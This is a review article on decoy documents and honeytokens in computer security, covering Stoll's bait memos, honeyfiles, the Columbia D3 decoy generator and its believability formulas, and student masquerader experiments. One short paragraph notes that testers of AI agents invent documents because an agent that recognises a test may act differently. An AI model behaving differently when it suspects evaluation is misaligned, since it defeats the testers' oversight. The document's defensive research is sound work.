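# Decoy Documents and Honeytokens: How Security Research Makes Fake Data Believable

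## What decoys and honeytokens are and how they catch intruders

In computer security, a decoy is a fake item that a defender places among real ones so that an intruder will use it or draw false conclusions from it. It may be a document, a password, a database record, a user account or a whole computer. Defenders use decoys because many intruders log in with stolen but valid passwords and work with the system's own tools, so conventional alarms have little to detect. The practice is about forty years old and still spreading. In September 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US government, issued its first guidance on decoys, as Starks (2026) reported in *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers*. According to *Learning Cyber Decoy Strategies* (gHale, 2026), the guidance names three uses for decoys: distracting intruders, detecting them and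 gathering intelligence about them.

### Stoll's bait files

Clifford Stoll made the first documented use of fake files in computer defence at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, according to Timmer, Liebowitz and colleagues (2022) in *TSM*. Stoll, an astronomer then working on the laboratory's computers, noticed a 75-cent error in the computer accounts in August 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring*. The error led to an intruder. The laboratory did no classified research and could have shut the intruder out. Instead, as Stoll (1988) recounts in *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, the staff let the intruder keep getting in, printed out the keystrokes, and watched over ten months as the same person attacked about 450 computers and got into more than 30.

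The printouts showed that the intruder had searched for words like "nuclear", "norad" and "sdi", short for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Technicians had traced the calls to one German city, but the intruder never stayed connected long enough for them to find the individual telephone.

Stoll's team put several fake memos about computing support for SDI research, full of government jargon, on an obscure laboratory computer. They added a mailing list and form letters in which a nonexistent secretary offered to mail further documents. They set the permissions so that only the owner and the system manager could read the files, and they attached alarms. The intruder found the files and read for more than an hour, long enough for the technicians to finish the trace.

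Nobody at the laboratory needed these memos for work, because the project they described was fictitious. The file permissions also kept ordinary users from opening them by accident. An alarm therefore meant that someone with system-manager powers was using them to look through other people's documents. An alarm on a genuine file would not justify that conclusion, because most people who open a genuine file have a reason to.

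A good file name might have been enough to trigger the alarm, but keeping the intruder connected for an hour required text that would satisfy someone who had been hunting for exactly this subject. Stoll had months of printouts from which to learn what that reader wanted, an advantage few later defenders have had. The invented secretary also drew a response. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote asking to join the mailing list and requesting classified information, which suggested that the German intruder had passed the material on. In March 1989, a West German official announced the arrest of three hackers for allegedly selling military passwords and codes to the Soviets, the Los Angeles Times reported.

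### Honeytokens and honeyfiles

By the early 2000s security researchers used the term "honeypot" for a computer that has no legitimate use and exists so that attackers will break into it under observation. Lance Spitzner, who ran a volunteer group that built honeypots, argued on a mailing list in February 2003 that their great advantage was that they produced few alerts. Spitzner wrote that an organisation might face 5,000 security alerts a day from its ordinary detectors, while a honeypot on the same network might produce five or ten, most of them worth acting on. The next day Paes de Barros (2003) replied, asking why the idea should be limited to computers when accounts and documents would work as well, and called such items "honeytokens".

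Spitzner adopted the word "honeytoken" in an article published by Symantec (2003) and defined it as "a honeypot that is not a computer". The one requirement is that nobody has an authorised use for it. Spitzner's standard example is a hospital database holding a medical record for "John F. Kennedy". A hospital has hundreds of staff with valid access to thousands or millions of records, and trying to work out who may see which record produces too many false alarms to be useful. But no patient of that name exists, so no doctor or nurse needs the record, and an employee who opens it is probably browsing. A fake credit card number works the same way. The defender puts it in a database and adds a one-line rule to the network monitor that raises an alert if the number crosses the network. Spitzner cautioned that an alert may point to a thief or to a confused employee, and that other evidence is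 needed to tell which.

Yuill, Zappe and colleagues (2004), in *Honeyfiles*, turned Stoll's improvisation into a system that any user of a shared file server could operate. The user adds a file's name to a list, and the server checks every file access against that list. On a match, it logs the event and emails the user the file's name and the network address of the computer that opened it. Because the alarm runs on the server, an intruder who has taken over the user's own machine cannot easily find it or switch it off.

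Honeyfiles require little fakery. Yuill and colleagues left the files' contents out of their paper and relied on name and location. They argue that an intruder who has just arrived does not know what belongs in the file space, sees only a directory entry, and usually has nothing to check it against. To learn more, the intruder must open the file, which sets off the alarm. A name like "passwords.txt" suits an intruder who browses or searches by keyword. If the intruder copies whole directories, the file doesn't need to be tempting, and a dull name such as "sysrun1.dll" blends in better. The owner also needs to remember which file is fake, so Yuill and colleagues suggest a name that looks odd only to its owner, such as "complete-passwords.txt" for someone who keeps no partial password files.

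The system raises false alarms when backup programs and search tools open every file, and in a folder that many people share, someone is bound to open a decoy by mistake. An intruder who records the owner's keystrokes can learn which files the owner really uses and touch only those. A decoy that is supposed to be in daily use also looks wrong if nobody has modified it for a year. One proposed fix is to have the server refresh the dates automatically.

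In their small test, three students skilled in computer security broke into a practice network that contained the system, and at least one honeyfile caught each of them. Yuill and colleagues do not report how many honeyfiles and ordinary files there were, so nobody can work out how often a student opening files at random would have opened a honeyfile. The students also found the files, which were error reports and manuals for a mainframe, rather boring and did not search hard. Perhaps the more useful finding came from building the practice network. A honeyfile sits among real files, which make it more believable. The practice network had no real files, and they found it unexpectedly laborious to make invented files, contents and dates agree with one another.

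### Three purposes and the realism each needs

Shortly after the word "honeytoken" appeared, Knobbe (2003) complained on the same mailing list that people were about to use it for several older tricks. Knobbe distinguished the honeytoken, which attracts an intruder, from the "deception pool", which hides a real document among false ones, and the "copy-bug", a mark that identifies an illegal copy. Their respective purposes are to detect an intruder, waste a thief's effort and trace a leak. These purposes require different kinds of realism, and a good deal of confusion about whether a decoy is "realistic enough" comes from treating them as the same.

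A detection decoy only has to look real until it sets off the alarm. Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues conclude in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* that an interesting file name may matter more than believable contents, since the attacker may have to open the file to judge it, and opening it is enough to alert the defender. Spitzner used the same reasoning to answer an objection from Adrian Lamo, a hacker known for claiming to have broken into large companies. Lamo told Thompson (2003), in *A New Way to Catch a Hacker*, that honeytokens didn't worry him because he ran credit checks to make sure stolen Social Security numbers were genuine. Spitzner replied that the check comes too late if the alarm goes off when someone first accesses the record.

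Spitzner is right about a database record, but the answer depends on what triggers the alert. Many honeytokens are passwords or access keys that raise an alert only when somebody tries to log in with them, so a thief can copy and examine a key before deciding whether to use it. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) analyses this problem using economic theory. In its model, a defender who badly wants to detect intruders mixes fake and genuine keys so that an intruder is only just willing to try one. However, an intruder who is that undecided also has the most to gain from checking the key first. Easier checking can, under some conditions, reduce the number of decoy alerts without reducing attacks on the genuine keys, so a month with few alerts may mean only that thieves have become better at spotting decoys.

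Some intruders try stolen credentials without examining them first. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes a group of honeypots that served fake Amazon cloud credentials in the kind of configuration file where careless developers leave real ones. Over six days in the late summer of 2026, an automated script running from six rented machines stole 53 of them and tried each within ten seconds of the theft. The script began each run with a probe meant to detect traps but went ahead anyway, and no person checked whether the files looked plausible. The right format and location were enough for this script to try the credentials.

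Fakes meant to waste a thief's effort must be much more convincing than fakes meant only for detection, because they have to keep looking real after the thief opens them. Knobbe's example of a deception pool is a folder of research results numbered 00001 to 99999, of which only number 77453 is genuine. A thief who cannot tell them apart and tests them in random order will open 50,000 files on average to find the right one. If the fakes all share an odd phrase, the thief can rule them out with a single text search. Each fake must therefore resemble the real document but differ from the other fakes. Bowen and colleagues wanted to waste thieves' effort as well as detect them, and hoped eventually to flood the market for stolen data with so much false data that the real data would lose its value.

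In November 2025 the security firm Resecurity noticed hackers probing its public services and built a fake business application that they could enter through a fake employee account. The application held more than 28,000 consumer records and 190,000 payment records, which the firm made from data already circulating after earlier breaches. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Trap Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters in Honeypot*, the intruders sent over 188,000 requests between December 12 and 24 to extract the data, and in January they boasted online of having hacked the company. This account comes from Resecurity itself, and the group maintained that it had seen through the ruse. Firmer evidence that decoys waste attackers' effort is scarce. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre plans to deploy two million honeytokens, partly to make attackers spend time on false leads, but its trial with 121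 organisations found that outcomes are hard to measure, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reported.

A defender can trace a leak with genuine documents by making each copy slightly different and recording who received which. Pete Herzog, a security consultant, told Thompson about putting memos with particular typing errors into company databases and then watching the network to see where the errors turned up. Spitzner proposed adding bait by sending every executive an email with a different false login for the same fake finance server. When someone tries one of the logins, it identifies the mailbox the intruder has been reading. Each marker must be unique but too ordinary for the thief to notice and correct. It must also remain detectable in transit, because a thief who compresses and encrypts the files before sending them out hides the typing error from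 any monitor on the network.

### Adversaries and chance rates

How convincing a decoy has to be also depends on what the intruder already knows. An outsider who breaks in does not know at first what the organisation's files normally look like. A masquerader uses another person's account, perhaps a colleague's, and may know the organisation well but not how that person keeps files. An insider with valid access, whom Bowen and colleagues call a traitor, uses their own account, has legitimate reasons to open many files, and may know that the project or patient described in a decoy does not exist. According to Bowen and colleagues, an outsider who installs hidden control software on an internal machine becomes an insider in effect. Yuill's honeyfiles rely on the intruder's ignorance, which may not last if the intruder can watch and learn.

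In this research, a distinguisher is anyone or anything that tries to tell decoys from real items, such as a person reading carefully or a program comparing dates and word counts. Bowen and colleagues, who formally defined a list of decoy properties, measure believability by showing the distinguisher one real document and one decoy and asking which is real. Against a perfect decoy, no distinguisher can do better than random guessing, which is right 50 percent of the time.

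The chance rate depends on the ratio of real files to decoys. If one real file sits among nine decoys, a thief who picks at random finds it 10 percent of the time, so a distinguisher that succeeds in 30 percent of trials does three times as well as chance. A distinguisher that scores 50 percent on pairs of one real file and one decoy does no better than chance, even though its score is higher. The ratio also affects how often the alarm goes off. A random first choice trips it 90 percent of the time when nine of the ten files are decoys, but only 10 percent of the time when one is. In the second case, the defender depends on the thief opening more files or on the decoy having the most tempting name.

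People who test AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by reading files and using software, now face a similar problem. To see how an agent behaves among a company's documents, they invent the documents. The agent needs to take them as real throughout the test, because an agent that recognises they are fake may act differently from how it would in real use.

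## The Columbia decoy document system and its list of decoy properties

Stoll and the users of Yuill's server had to set up each decoy by hand. In 2009, Bowen and colleagues at Columbia University set out to generate decoy documents automatically and in large numbers, to catch people already inside an organisation's network. To specify what the program should produce, they listed seven properties a good decoy should have and wrote a formula for each, and researchers still work from that list.

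Bowen and colleagues also sorted attackers into four levels of skill. The least skilled attacker only looks at the files. A more careful one checks outside evidence, such as by looking up the name on a fake account in an online phone directory. The third has the best available tools and informants who know the organisation. The most dangerous is a highly privileged user who may know that the system contains decoys and tries to analyse or disable them. The researchers wanted decoys that would hold up even against this user, just as an encrypted message stays unreadable without the key even to someone who knows which cipher is in use. In 2009 they described how to achieve this as an open problem.

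### Believable and variable decoys

In the believability test, which asks an attacker to pick the real document out of a pair, the tester draws the real one at random from all the authentic documents. The result of the experiment, Exp, is 1 if the attacker is right and 0 otherwise. A decoy is perfect when

Pr[Exp = 1] = 1/2

The idea comes from the definition of perfect secrecy in cryptography, under which an eavesdropper learns nothing about the original message from the encrypted one. Its advantage is that it gives researchers a definite way to show that a decoy is flawed, which is to build a distinguisher that is right more than half the time. Showing that a decoy is perfect is much harder, because even if ten distinguishers fail, an eleventh might work.

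Under the 2009 definition, the attacker may use only information in the two documents. That rules out the phone directory, so a decoy could pass the test and still fail against the second level of attacker. Bowen's doctoral thesis, *Design and Analysis of Decoy Systems for Computer Security* (2011), dropped this restriction and allowed any investigation within a fixed limit on time, computing power or money. This seems clearly better, because many decoys would survive a minute of checking but not an hour, and under the revised definition the tester must state how much checking the decoy has to withstand.

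Suppose a user has 80 files, mostly letters and lecture notes, and the decoy is called "credit card". The real document is chosen at random, so it will probably be a letter or lecture notes. An attacker who suspects a trap can pick the duller of the two documents as the real one and will usually be right, however convincing the decoy's contents are. A file far more tempting than its neighbours is therefore not believable as the formula defines it, at least to someone who knows that decoys exist.

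Variability extends the test to a series of decoys. The attacker sees all the decoys made so far, knows they are fake, and then takes the test on the next one. If the decoys are perfectly variable, the attacker's chance of success is still 1/2. Bowen and colleagues call a decoy an "N-strong variant" if the attacker can recognise it only after studying N earlier ones, so a higher N is better. A set of 100 decoys that all contained the same sentence would fail badly.

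Taken literally, this seems to forbid templates. In *Bait and Snitch*, a later paper from the same group, Voris, Jermyn and colleagues offer a more practical standard, that decoys should differ from one another about as much as the real documents around them do. Real tax forms share most of their wording, so fake ones can too, but personal letters that all shared a paragraph would look wrong.

### Enticing and conspicuous decoys

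To define enticingness, Bowen and colleagues write M for all the documents on the system and P for the ones the attacker would prefer to have. A document m is enticing if

Pr[m → M | m ∈ P] > ε, where ε > 1/|M|

The arrow means that the attacker chooses m from M. A random choice hits any particular file with probability 1/|M|, so an enticing document in a collection of 100 must attract the attacker more than 1 percent of the time. An enticing decoy is one that the attacker chooses with the same probability as the documents in P. Read strictly, this definition excludes a decoy that is twice as tempting as any real document, which can't be the intention. Voris and colleagues ask for a probability "at least equal" to that of the real documents.

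The bigger difficulty is that the defender usually doesn't know P. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that enticement depends on what the attacker wants, and suggest ways around this. The defender can use items with a known black-market value, such as passwords and card numbers. The defender can also collect common search terms from fields like finance and medicine, write decoys that contain them, and count how often the decoys appear among the first ten search results. *Deception for Cyber Defence* (2022) takes a similar approach. It assumes that an intruder wants the documents a honeyfile protects and will search for their topics, so the honeyfile should cover the same topics.

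Each of these methods measures how well a decoy matches a guess about the attacker. A file full of banking terms could rank first in every such search and still not interest Stoll's intruder. Without records like Stoll's printouts, a defender can estimate enticingness only for attackers whose aims can safely be assumed, such as thieves who sell whatever they steal. The alternative is to let intruders in and record what they open.

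Conspicuousness looks easier to measure, because it depends on how many actions a user must take before the decoy comes into view. Files on the desktop at login need no actions and belong to the set V0, files that appear after one action belong to V1, and so on. For a decoy that first appears after n actions, the formula multiplies the probabilities of reaching each view along the way:

Pr[V0] × Pr[V1] × … × Pr[Vn] > ε

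If an intruder opens the right folder half the time and then the right subfolder one time in five, a decoy in that subfolder scores 0.1. A file on the desktop scores 1. The definition requires only that ε be greater than zero, so any file an intruder has some chance of reaching can qualify as conspicuous, which makes the score more informative than the label.

Search complicates the count of actions because it can bring up a file from anywhere on the disk in one action, but only if the intruder types the right words, which depend on what the intruder wants. Conspicuousness therefore depends partly on the intruder's interests, as enticingness does. Bowen and colleagues propose measuring both by the number of decoys among the first ten search results. A defender can't tell from that number whether intruders missed a decoy because it was hard to find or because it didn't interest them. To find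 out, someone would have to change the decoy's name while keeping its location fixed, or the reverse.

The group has not settled on which property matters most. The 2009 paper says it is enticingness in one passage and detectability in another, and Bowen's thesis names detectability and believability. Some of the disagreement may come from treating these as properties of a decoy system in general. *Application Layer Cyber Deception without Developer Interaction* (2024), which compares technical methods of deception, leaves out believability, enticingness, conspicuousness and variability because they depend mainly on the names and contents a defender chooses. That seems right, because the same tool can produce a tempting file or a dull one, and different people find different files tempting.

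### What the owner knows and the thief does not

Decoys also have to coexist with the people who use the system. Non-interference means that a legitimate user's chance of successfully opening any real document is the same with decoys present as without them. Differentiability means that the owner can always tell which files are fake. Bowen and colleagues define it by giving the owner the attacker's test and requiring a perfect score:

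Pr[Exp = 1] = 1/2 for the thief, and Pr[Exp = 1] = 1 for the owner

A decoy has to look real to a thief (believability), but the owner has to be able to tell that it is fake (differentiability). The owner therefore needs to know something that isn't in the files, because a thief could apply any rule based only on the real and decoy documents. Voris and colleagues accept that the two properties partly conflict, and they rely on the owner's familiarity with their own data. Someone who has used one bank for ten years will recognise a statement from a different bank as a fake, while a stranger probably won't. This works against outsiders and most masqueraders, but less well against a close colleague, and hardly at all against a traitor who handles the same files every day.

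Large numbers of decoys make it harder for owners to find their own files. Bowen and colleagues imagine storing a hundred decoys for every real document, so that a thief who copies the whole disk would struggle to pick out the real ones. The owner would have to search through the same decoys. Automation adds to the difficulty, since people who write a fake invoice themselves will probably recognise it later, as Voris and colleagues point out, but they have no memory of one that a program made.

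One possible solution is to have software recognise the decoys. Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues, in *Designing Host and Network Sensors to Mitigate the Insider Threat*, add a hidden marker to every PDF on a machine. The marker is a random string in a real document and, in a decoy, a code that a program computes from words in the document and a secret key. Without the key, telling the two apart would mean defeating a standard cryptographic technique. Whenever someone opens a PDF, a monitoring program that holds the key recomputes the code and raises an alarm if it matches the marker. This applies the encryption analogy, and it should work even against an expert who knows about the scheme, though not against an administrator who can get the key.

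The Columbia group tested the program on a Windows machine with 108 decoys and 2,000 ordinary PDFs. It recognised every decoy that was loaded into memory, but antivirus scans set off false alarms, as backup programs do with honeyfiles. The group calls these decoys "perfectly believable", but that is true only of the marker. A thief can spot a fake tax return without examining the marker if the figures don't add up. The owner can't see the marker either, so it helps them only if the software gives a warning before the file opens.

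In *Lost in Translation*, Voris, Boggs and Stolfo wrote decoys in a language that the organisation doesn't use, so that the owner would recognise them as fake at a glance. They left company names and technical terms in English as bait. A thief would have to copy the text out and translate it, which takes time and gives the defender another chance to notice.

Their preliminary test dealt mostly with a side issue, whether a thief could find a decoy's source article by searching the web. They translated extracts from five articles through up to five languages in turn and then back into English. The longest passage shared with the original averaged about 12 percent of the extract after one translation and about 7 percent after two. A Google search for the first sentence still found one of the five articles in the top ten every time. A professor of Hebrew also rated the intelligibility of translations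 that ended in Hebrew, and the average score was 5 out of 10 after one or two translations and 4 after three. No owners or thieves took part, so the main claim remained untested. A lone Hebrew document among an English speaker's files might also look odd to a thief. *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011) examines the conflicts between the properties in two studies with human participants.

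The group has since added to the list. Bowen added expiration and the cost of making and maintaining a decoy. Expiration may be expressed as a half-life, the time it takes half of the potential attackers to recognise the decoy as fake. Voris and colleagues added stealth, meaning that the alarm must not alert the thief. Bowen leaves open whether the list is complete.

### The Decoy Document Distributor

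Bowen and colleagues built a website around these properties called the Decoy Document Distributor, or D3. A registered user asks for a type of document, such as a tax form, a medical report or a receipt. According to Voris and colleagues, D3 then fills in a template with personal and financial details from a database of fake identities. The user downloads the result and puts it among their own files. Forms suit an automatic system because the layout and most of the wording are fixed, so the program only has to generate the entries.

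A decoy is detectable if stealing it sets off an alert with probability at least ε, ideally 1. No single alarm comes close to 1 in every situation, so a D3 document can carry several that go off at different stages of a theft.

The first opportunity comes when the thief opens the file and a hidden element, called a beacon, makes the document contact a remote server. In a Word file, the beacon is an image stored on the server, which Word fetches to display the page. In a PDF, it is a short script. The request carries a code that identifies the document and reveals the network address of the reader's computer. The server then emails the document's owner.

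Bowen and colleagues sent both types of file to volunteers on the internet and asked them to open the files. In Microsoft Word or Adobe's PDF reader, 21 of 22 attempts produced a signal. This count assumes that four of the Word tests, which the paper lists under Adobe, took place in Word. None of the four attempts in other programs, such as Google Docs and Apple's Preview, produced a signal. The volunteers were cooperative, but a thief who reads the file on a disconnected computer may trigger no signal, as *WiP* (2024) notes, and one who watches the network may recognise the decoy from its attempt to connect. In the companion article, Bowen and colleagues concede that beacons in their current form may catch only the least sophisticated attackers. They were considering putting beacons in every document, including real ones, so that a connection would no longer give a decoy away.

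D3 documents also contain a marker, a unique pattern of words in a part of the file that viewing programs ignore. A monitor on the computer can detect it when a program loads the document, and a network monitor can detect it in outgoing traffic unless the thief has encrypted the file.

The last line of defence is a set of fake login details in the text, which can raise an alert wherever the thief takes them. The group used Columbia student accounts, Gmail accounts and online banking logins from a bank that asked to remain anonymous. For Gmail, a script regularly logs in to each account and reads the network addresses of the last five visits. It raises an alert if it finds an address other than its own, or if it can't log in, since a thief may have changed the password.

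These monitors also raise false alerts. Bowen reports that over five months, each of five Gmail accounts had between 132 and 140 failed logins in about 36,000 attempts, before any of the accounts had served as bait. That is an error rate below 0.4 percent, but almost one false alert per account per day. Most of the failures ended within minutes, when the script managed to log in again. A defender with hundreds of such accounts would still lose much of the benefit Spitzner saw in honeypots, their low number of alerts, unless the software waited before raising the alarm.

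PayPal accounts present a different problem because PayPal shows only the time of the last login, to the nearest minute. The monitor logs in every hour and checks whether that time matches the time of its own previous login, allowing a difference of 75 seconds. A thief who logs in within that window goes unnoticed. Bowen estimates that this would happen in about 2 percent of single attacks (75 seconds out of 3,600). Checking every half hour would give faster warnings but double the share of missed attacks to about 4 percent.

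### The honeypot trial

Real insider attacks are too rare for a university group to wait for one, so Bowen and colleagues tested their decoys on outsiders. They set up several Linux machines with home directories for three fictitious users, and filled them with 50 to 100 files of genuine personal data with the names changed. They placed several D3 decoys among these files, with names such as "stolen passwords", "credit card", "private data" and "Gmail AccountInfo". Software on the machines recorded the visitors' commands and the files they opened.

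The group first tried to recruit the automated attackers who guess passwords on the university network thousands of times a day. These attackers seemed interested only in adding the machines to botnets, networks of hijacked computers, and the group judged it too risky to let them continue. The group then posted the machines' addresses and working passwords in web forums and chat channels, in messages written to look like a novice's careless mistake.

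In the first week 20 different visitors logged in, judging by their network addresses and behaviour. Their visits lasted from minutes to hours, and nearly all opened decoys among the first few files they looked at. Six went further, with three attempts to log in to Gmail using details from a decoy, one password change on a fake Gmail account, one attempt to use university login details from the "stolen passwords" file, and at least two attempts to copy decoys off the machine. Five of the 20 visitors set off an alarm.

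This is hard to turn into a detection rate, because some visitors were probably just curious and would never have used a stolen password, and Bowen and colleagues had no good way to tell them from thieves. The system caught a quarter of the thieves if all 20 visitors were thieves, and half if only 10 were.

The trial also provides little evidence about insiders, because the visitors had no particular target and knew nothing about the supposed owners of the files. Bowen and colleagues say they had no good way to evaluate the system against traitors. In *Using decoy documents to detect masquerade attacks*, Berdychowski later exposed a server with decoy documents to hackers on the internet and found the decoys a useful addition to ordinary intrusion detection, but this was also a test on outsiders.

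Bowen and colleagues treat visitors' use of the fake logins as a sign that the visitors believed they were real. This is weak evidence, because trying a password takes almost no effort, and the script that stole fake Amazon credentials in 2026 tried them all without examining them.

The order in which visitors opened the files is more informative. If there were five decoys among 75 files, a visitor opening files at random would start with a decoy about 7 percent of the time. Nearly all the visitors opened one within their first few files, so the names almost certainly attracted them. This supports the group's remark that an attractive name may matter more than believable contents. The machines had no software for displaying Word or PDF documents, and the group left beacons out of the trial, so opening a decoy didn't set off an alarm. All five alarms came from visitors who read the contents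 and then used them. If opening a decoy had set off an alarm, nearly every visitor would have triggered one, including the merely curious.

The trial also did not compare tempting names with dull ones. A small check in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) comes closer. Intruders paid markedly less attention to cloud storage folders with placeholder names and obviously fake contents than to folders whose contents had plausible names. But the names and contents changed together, so the check can't separate their effects.

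## Where decoys are placed: experiments with people acting as data thieves

The Columbia honeypot trial involved only outsiders. To test decoys against masqueraders, Malek Ben Salem, a Columbia doctoral student, and Salvatore Stolfo, Ben Salem's adviser, recruited students to act as masqueraders. *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* reports two studies, one with the computers' owners and one with people who pretended to steal from the computers. *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (Ben Salem, 2012) describes both at greater length.

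### The owners and the thieves

In the owners' study, 52 computer science students downloaded decoys from D3 and hid them on their own computers. They were split into four groups of 13, with each student planting 10, 20, 30 or 40 decoys depending on the group, for a total of 1,300. The students chose folders and file names that they hoped would tempt a thief without interfering with their own work. One student, who had never filed a joint tax return or known anyone called Sylvia, named a decoy "TaxReturnSylvia.pdf". For about a week, a monitoring program recorded every time someone or something opened, copied or zipped a decoy. Ben Salem ignored activity from the first hour, when the students were still moving and renaming files.

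For the thieves' study, Ben Salem prepared a lab computer with more than 100,000 files, copied from a machine that university researchers had used for years. At least 80 of the files held personal information useful for fraud. Ben Salem added 10, 20, 30 or 40 decoys to the folders those researchers had used most often. Forty computer science students acted as thieves, ten for each number of decoys, and each had 15 minutes at the machine.

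The students read a scenario in which they were close to bankruptcy after stock market losses and a car accident. They shared an office with John Smith, who had won a promotion he didn't deserve and kept his passwords on his laptop because he couldn't remember them. Smith had gone to buy lunch and left the laptop logged in. The students had to find information worth money without getting caught, and they didn't know that the laptop contained decoys.

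| Decoys planted | Accidental touches by 13 owners in about a week | Touches by 10 thieves in 15 minutes each | Average time to a thief's first touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 56 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 6 | 71 | 1.2 minutes |
| 30 | 9 | 90 | 1.6 minutes |
| 40 | 24 | 96 | 1.3 minutes |

### How quickly the decoys caught thieves

In a conference talk, Ben Salem and Stolfo (2011) reported that decoys caught every masquerader within ten minutes and more than 40 percent of them within the first minute. The thesis chapter on the experiment supports both figures. Seventeen of the 40 thieves (42.5 percent) touched a decoy in the first minute, ten more in the second, and the rest within ten minutes. *On the Design and Execution of Cyber-Security User Studies* gives the same counts. The concluding chapter of the thesis gives 35 percent for the first minute, which would be 14 people and is probably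 an error.

The thieves averaged 9.6 decoy touches each, far more than they would have made by opening files at random. Their sessions averaged about 140 file accesses every two minutes, or roughly 1,000 in 15 minutes. Even with 40 decoys on the disk, only one file in 2,500 was fake, so random access would have produced about 0.4 decoy touches per thief.

Thieves don't open files at random, though, so a fairer comparison leaves out the music and program files. Forty decoys beside about 80 genuine files of personal information make up a third of the files worth stealing. A thief picking at random from those 120 files would have a better than 95 percent chance of opening at least one decoy in eight tries. With ten decoys, the thief would need 23 tries for the same chance, so catching all ten people in that group is the more impressive result.

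Ben Salem calculates that if each thief had a 10 percent chance of going undetected for ten minutes, the probability of catching all 40 would be 0.9^40, or about 1.5 percent. Catching all 40 is therefore good evidence for a detection rate above 90 percent among people like these, but the total combines four arrangements of decoys. For any one arrangement, catching ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 74 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

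Ben Salem also compared the thieves with 20 students who had no instructions to steal. Ten needed Smith's laptop to finish an urgent report because their own had broken down, and ten could do whatever they liked. The laptop held 30 decoys, of which the thieves touched nine on average, the report writers 0.05 and the others none. Ten people can't average 0.05 whole touches, so that figure must contain an error, but hardly one large enough to matter. Most of the students who were free to choose left the laptop alone, so their average of zero is weak evidence of how decoys affect someone who is merely nosy.

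### Location against temptation

The most successful decoy was a payment receipt in a desktop folder called "Important". It was not in the set of ten decoys, so only 30 thieves had the chance to find it, and it caught 28 of them. The next most successful were a budget plan in "Notes" and some medical test results in "Insurance", which were also desktop folders. Receipts stored elsewhere did worse than the medical results, although the thieves were after money. Ben Salem concludes that a decoy's conspicuousness matters more than its enticingness.

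That may be true, but the experiment can't establish it, because Ben Salem did not vary name and location separately. Opening a file set off the alarm, so only the names of files and folders could tempt a thief, and "Important" and "Insurance" are tempting names for someone hunting for financial information. The "Notes" and "Insurance" decoys were present only in the group with 40, so their high ranking is based on ten people.

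The evidence that some locations are useless is stronger. Nine of the 40 decoys caught nobody. Decoys in the Windows system folder and the browser's cookies folder set off false alarms for owners but caught no thieves.

Location also complicates the advice about how many decoys to use. Ben Salem recommends 20 as the best compromise, because thieves took three times as long to touch a decoy when there were only ten, and going from 20 to 40 added just 2.5 touches per thief. But the ten-decoy group was also the only one with no decoy in the "Important" folder. With one there, ten decoys might have worked as quickly as 20.

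The two thieves who took longest to catch lasted about ten minutes, even with 30 and 40 decoys in place. One was interested in Smith's online banking, ignored the My Documents folder where most of the decoys were, and was caught by a decoy among the browser's bookmarks. The other guessed that anything valuable would be in the administrator's folder and touched only the one decoy there, so adding more decoys to My Documents would not have caught either thief sooner.

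### Thieves who search

About 88 percent of the decoy touches came from students playing thieves who browsed through folders, and only 12 percent came from a search tool. The students all knew how to use desktop search, but Ben Salem thinks most avoided it because the scenario penalised them if anyone discovered what they had done. Many said they had tried to leave the computer as they found it.

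The preference for conspicuous places therefore depends partly on the instructions given to participants. When thieves search by keyword and don't mind leaving traces, the words in a decoy matter more than the folder it is in, and Ben Salem's ranking of the two properties could well be reversed.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* cites measurements showing that programs scanning for cloud storage choose their targets partly by how plausible the names look. Location still matters, because an intruder with stolen credentials can find only what those credentials open. The designers therefore put their decoy storage in the same account as the company's working systems and did not isolate it.

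### Accidental alarms

The 52 owners touched their own decoys 41 times in about a week, or a little less than once each on average. Ben Salem describes this as encouraging, but it is less so for a large organisation. At the rate seen in the group with 20 decoys, a company with 1,000 employees would get about 460 false alarms a week, nearly all of them in weeks with no theft.

According to Ben Salem, accidental touches grow faster than the number of decoys. The totals for 10, 20 and 30 decoys (2, 6 and 9) are too small to show much of a curve, and one student made nine of the 24 touches in the group with 40. The other 12 students in that group still averaged 1.25 touches each, compared with 0.15 in the group with ten decoys. Touches therefore probably do grow faster than the number of decoys, though the exact shape of the curve is unknown.

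The Downloads folder produced the most false alarms, nine, and one person caused eight of them. The My Music folder came second, probably because media players open every file there to look for new songs. Such scans can set off alarms even when the owner knows exactly which files are fake. Keeping decoys out of folders that programs scan would remove some of these alarms.

A defender could also wait for several touches before reacting, as Voris and colleagues suggest in *Bait and Snitch*. With 20 decoys, the average thief touched seven in 15 minutes, while most owners touched none or one in a week. However, the thief who went straight to the administrator's folder touched only one, so even a defender who waited for just two touches would have missed that person.

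The translated decoys that Voris and colleagues proposed in *Lost in Translation* were also meant to help owners. But if opening the file sets off the alarm, an owner who sees a page of Hebrew has already triggered it. The foreign text only saves them reading time. To prevent the alarm, the file name would have to be foreign too, and a thief browsing for passwords would probably skip a name they couldn't read.

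Translating decoys would reduce false alarms more if the defender ignored the opening of the file and waited for someone to copy the text out for translation, though the warning would come later. Voris and colleagues also suggest choosing a language that fits the employee's background, so that the file looks less out of place. This seems to work against their main purpose, because an employee who reads Polish may well have real documents in Polish. They planned a user study modelled on Ben Salem's that would vary the amount of translation.

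### The study with 160 users

Ben Salem's thesis also combined decoys with a program that learns how an owner normally searches and opens files. On its own, the program wrongly flagged 1.12 percent of the owners' two-minute periods, or about one false alarm every three hours. Checking its alerts against decoy touches lowered the rate to 0.77 percent, and the combined system still detected all the thieves.

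In *Active authentication using file system decoys and user behavior modeling*, Voris, Song and colleagues (2019) tested a system that combines the two methods in a study with 160 people, using software to distribute the decoys. They report that the decoys did not interfere with normal work. They say the system will detect an intrusion within 15 minutes with 95 percent accuracy and at most one false alarm in 40 hours.

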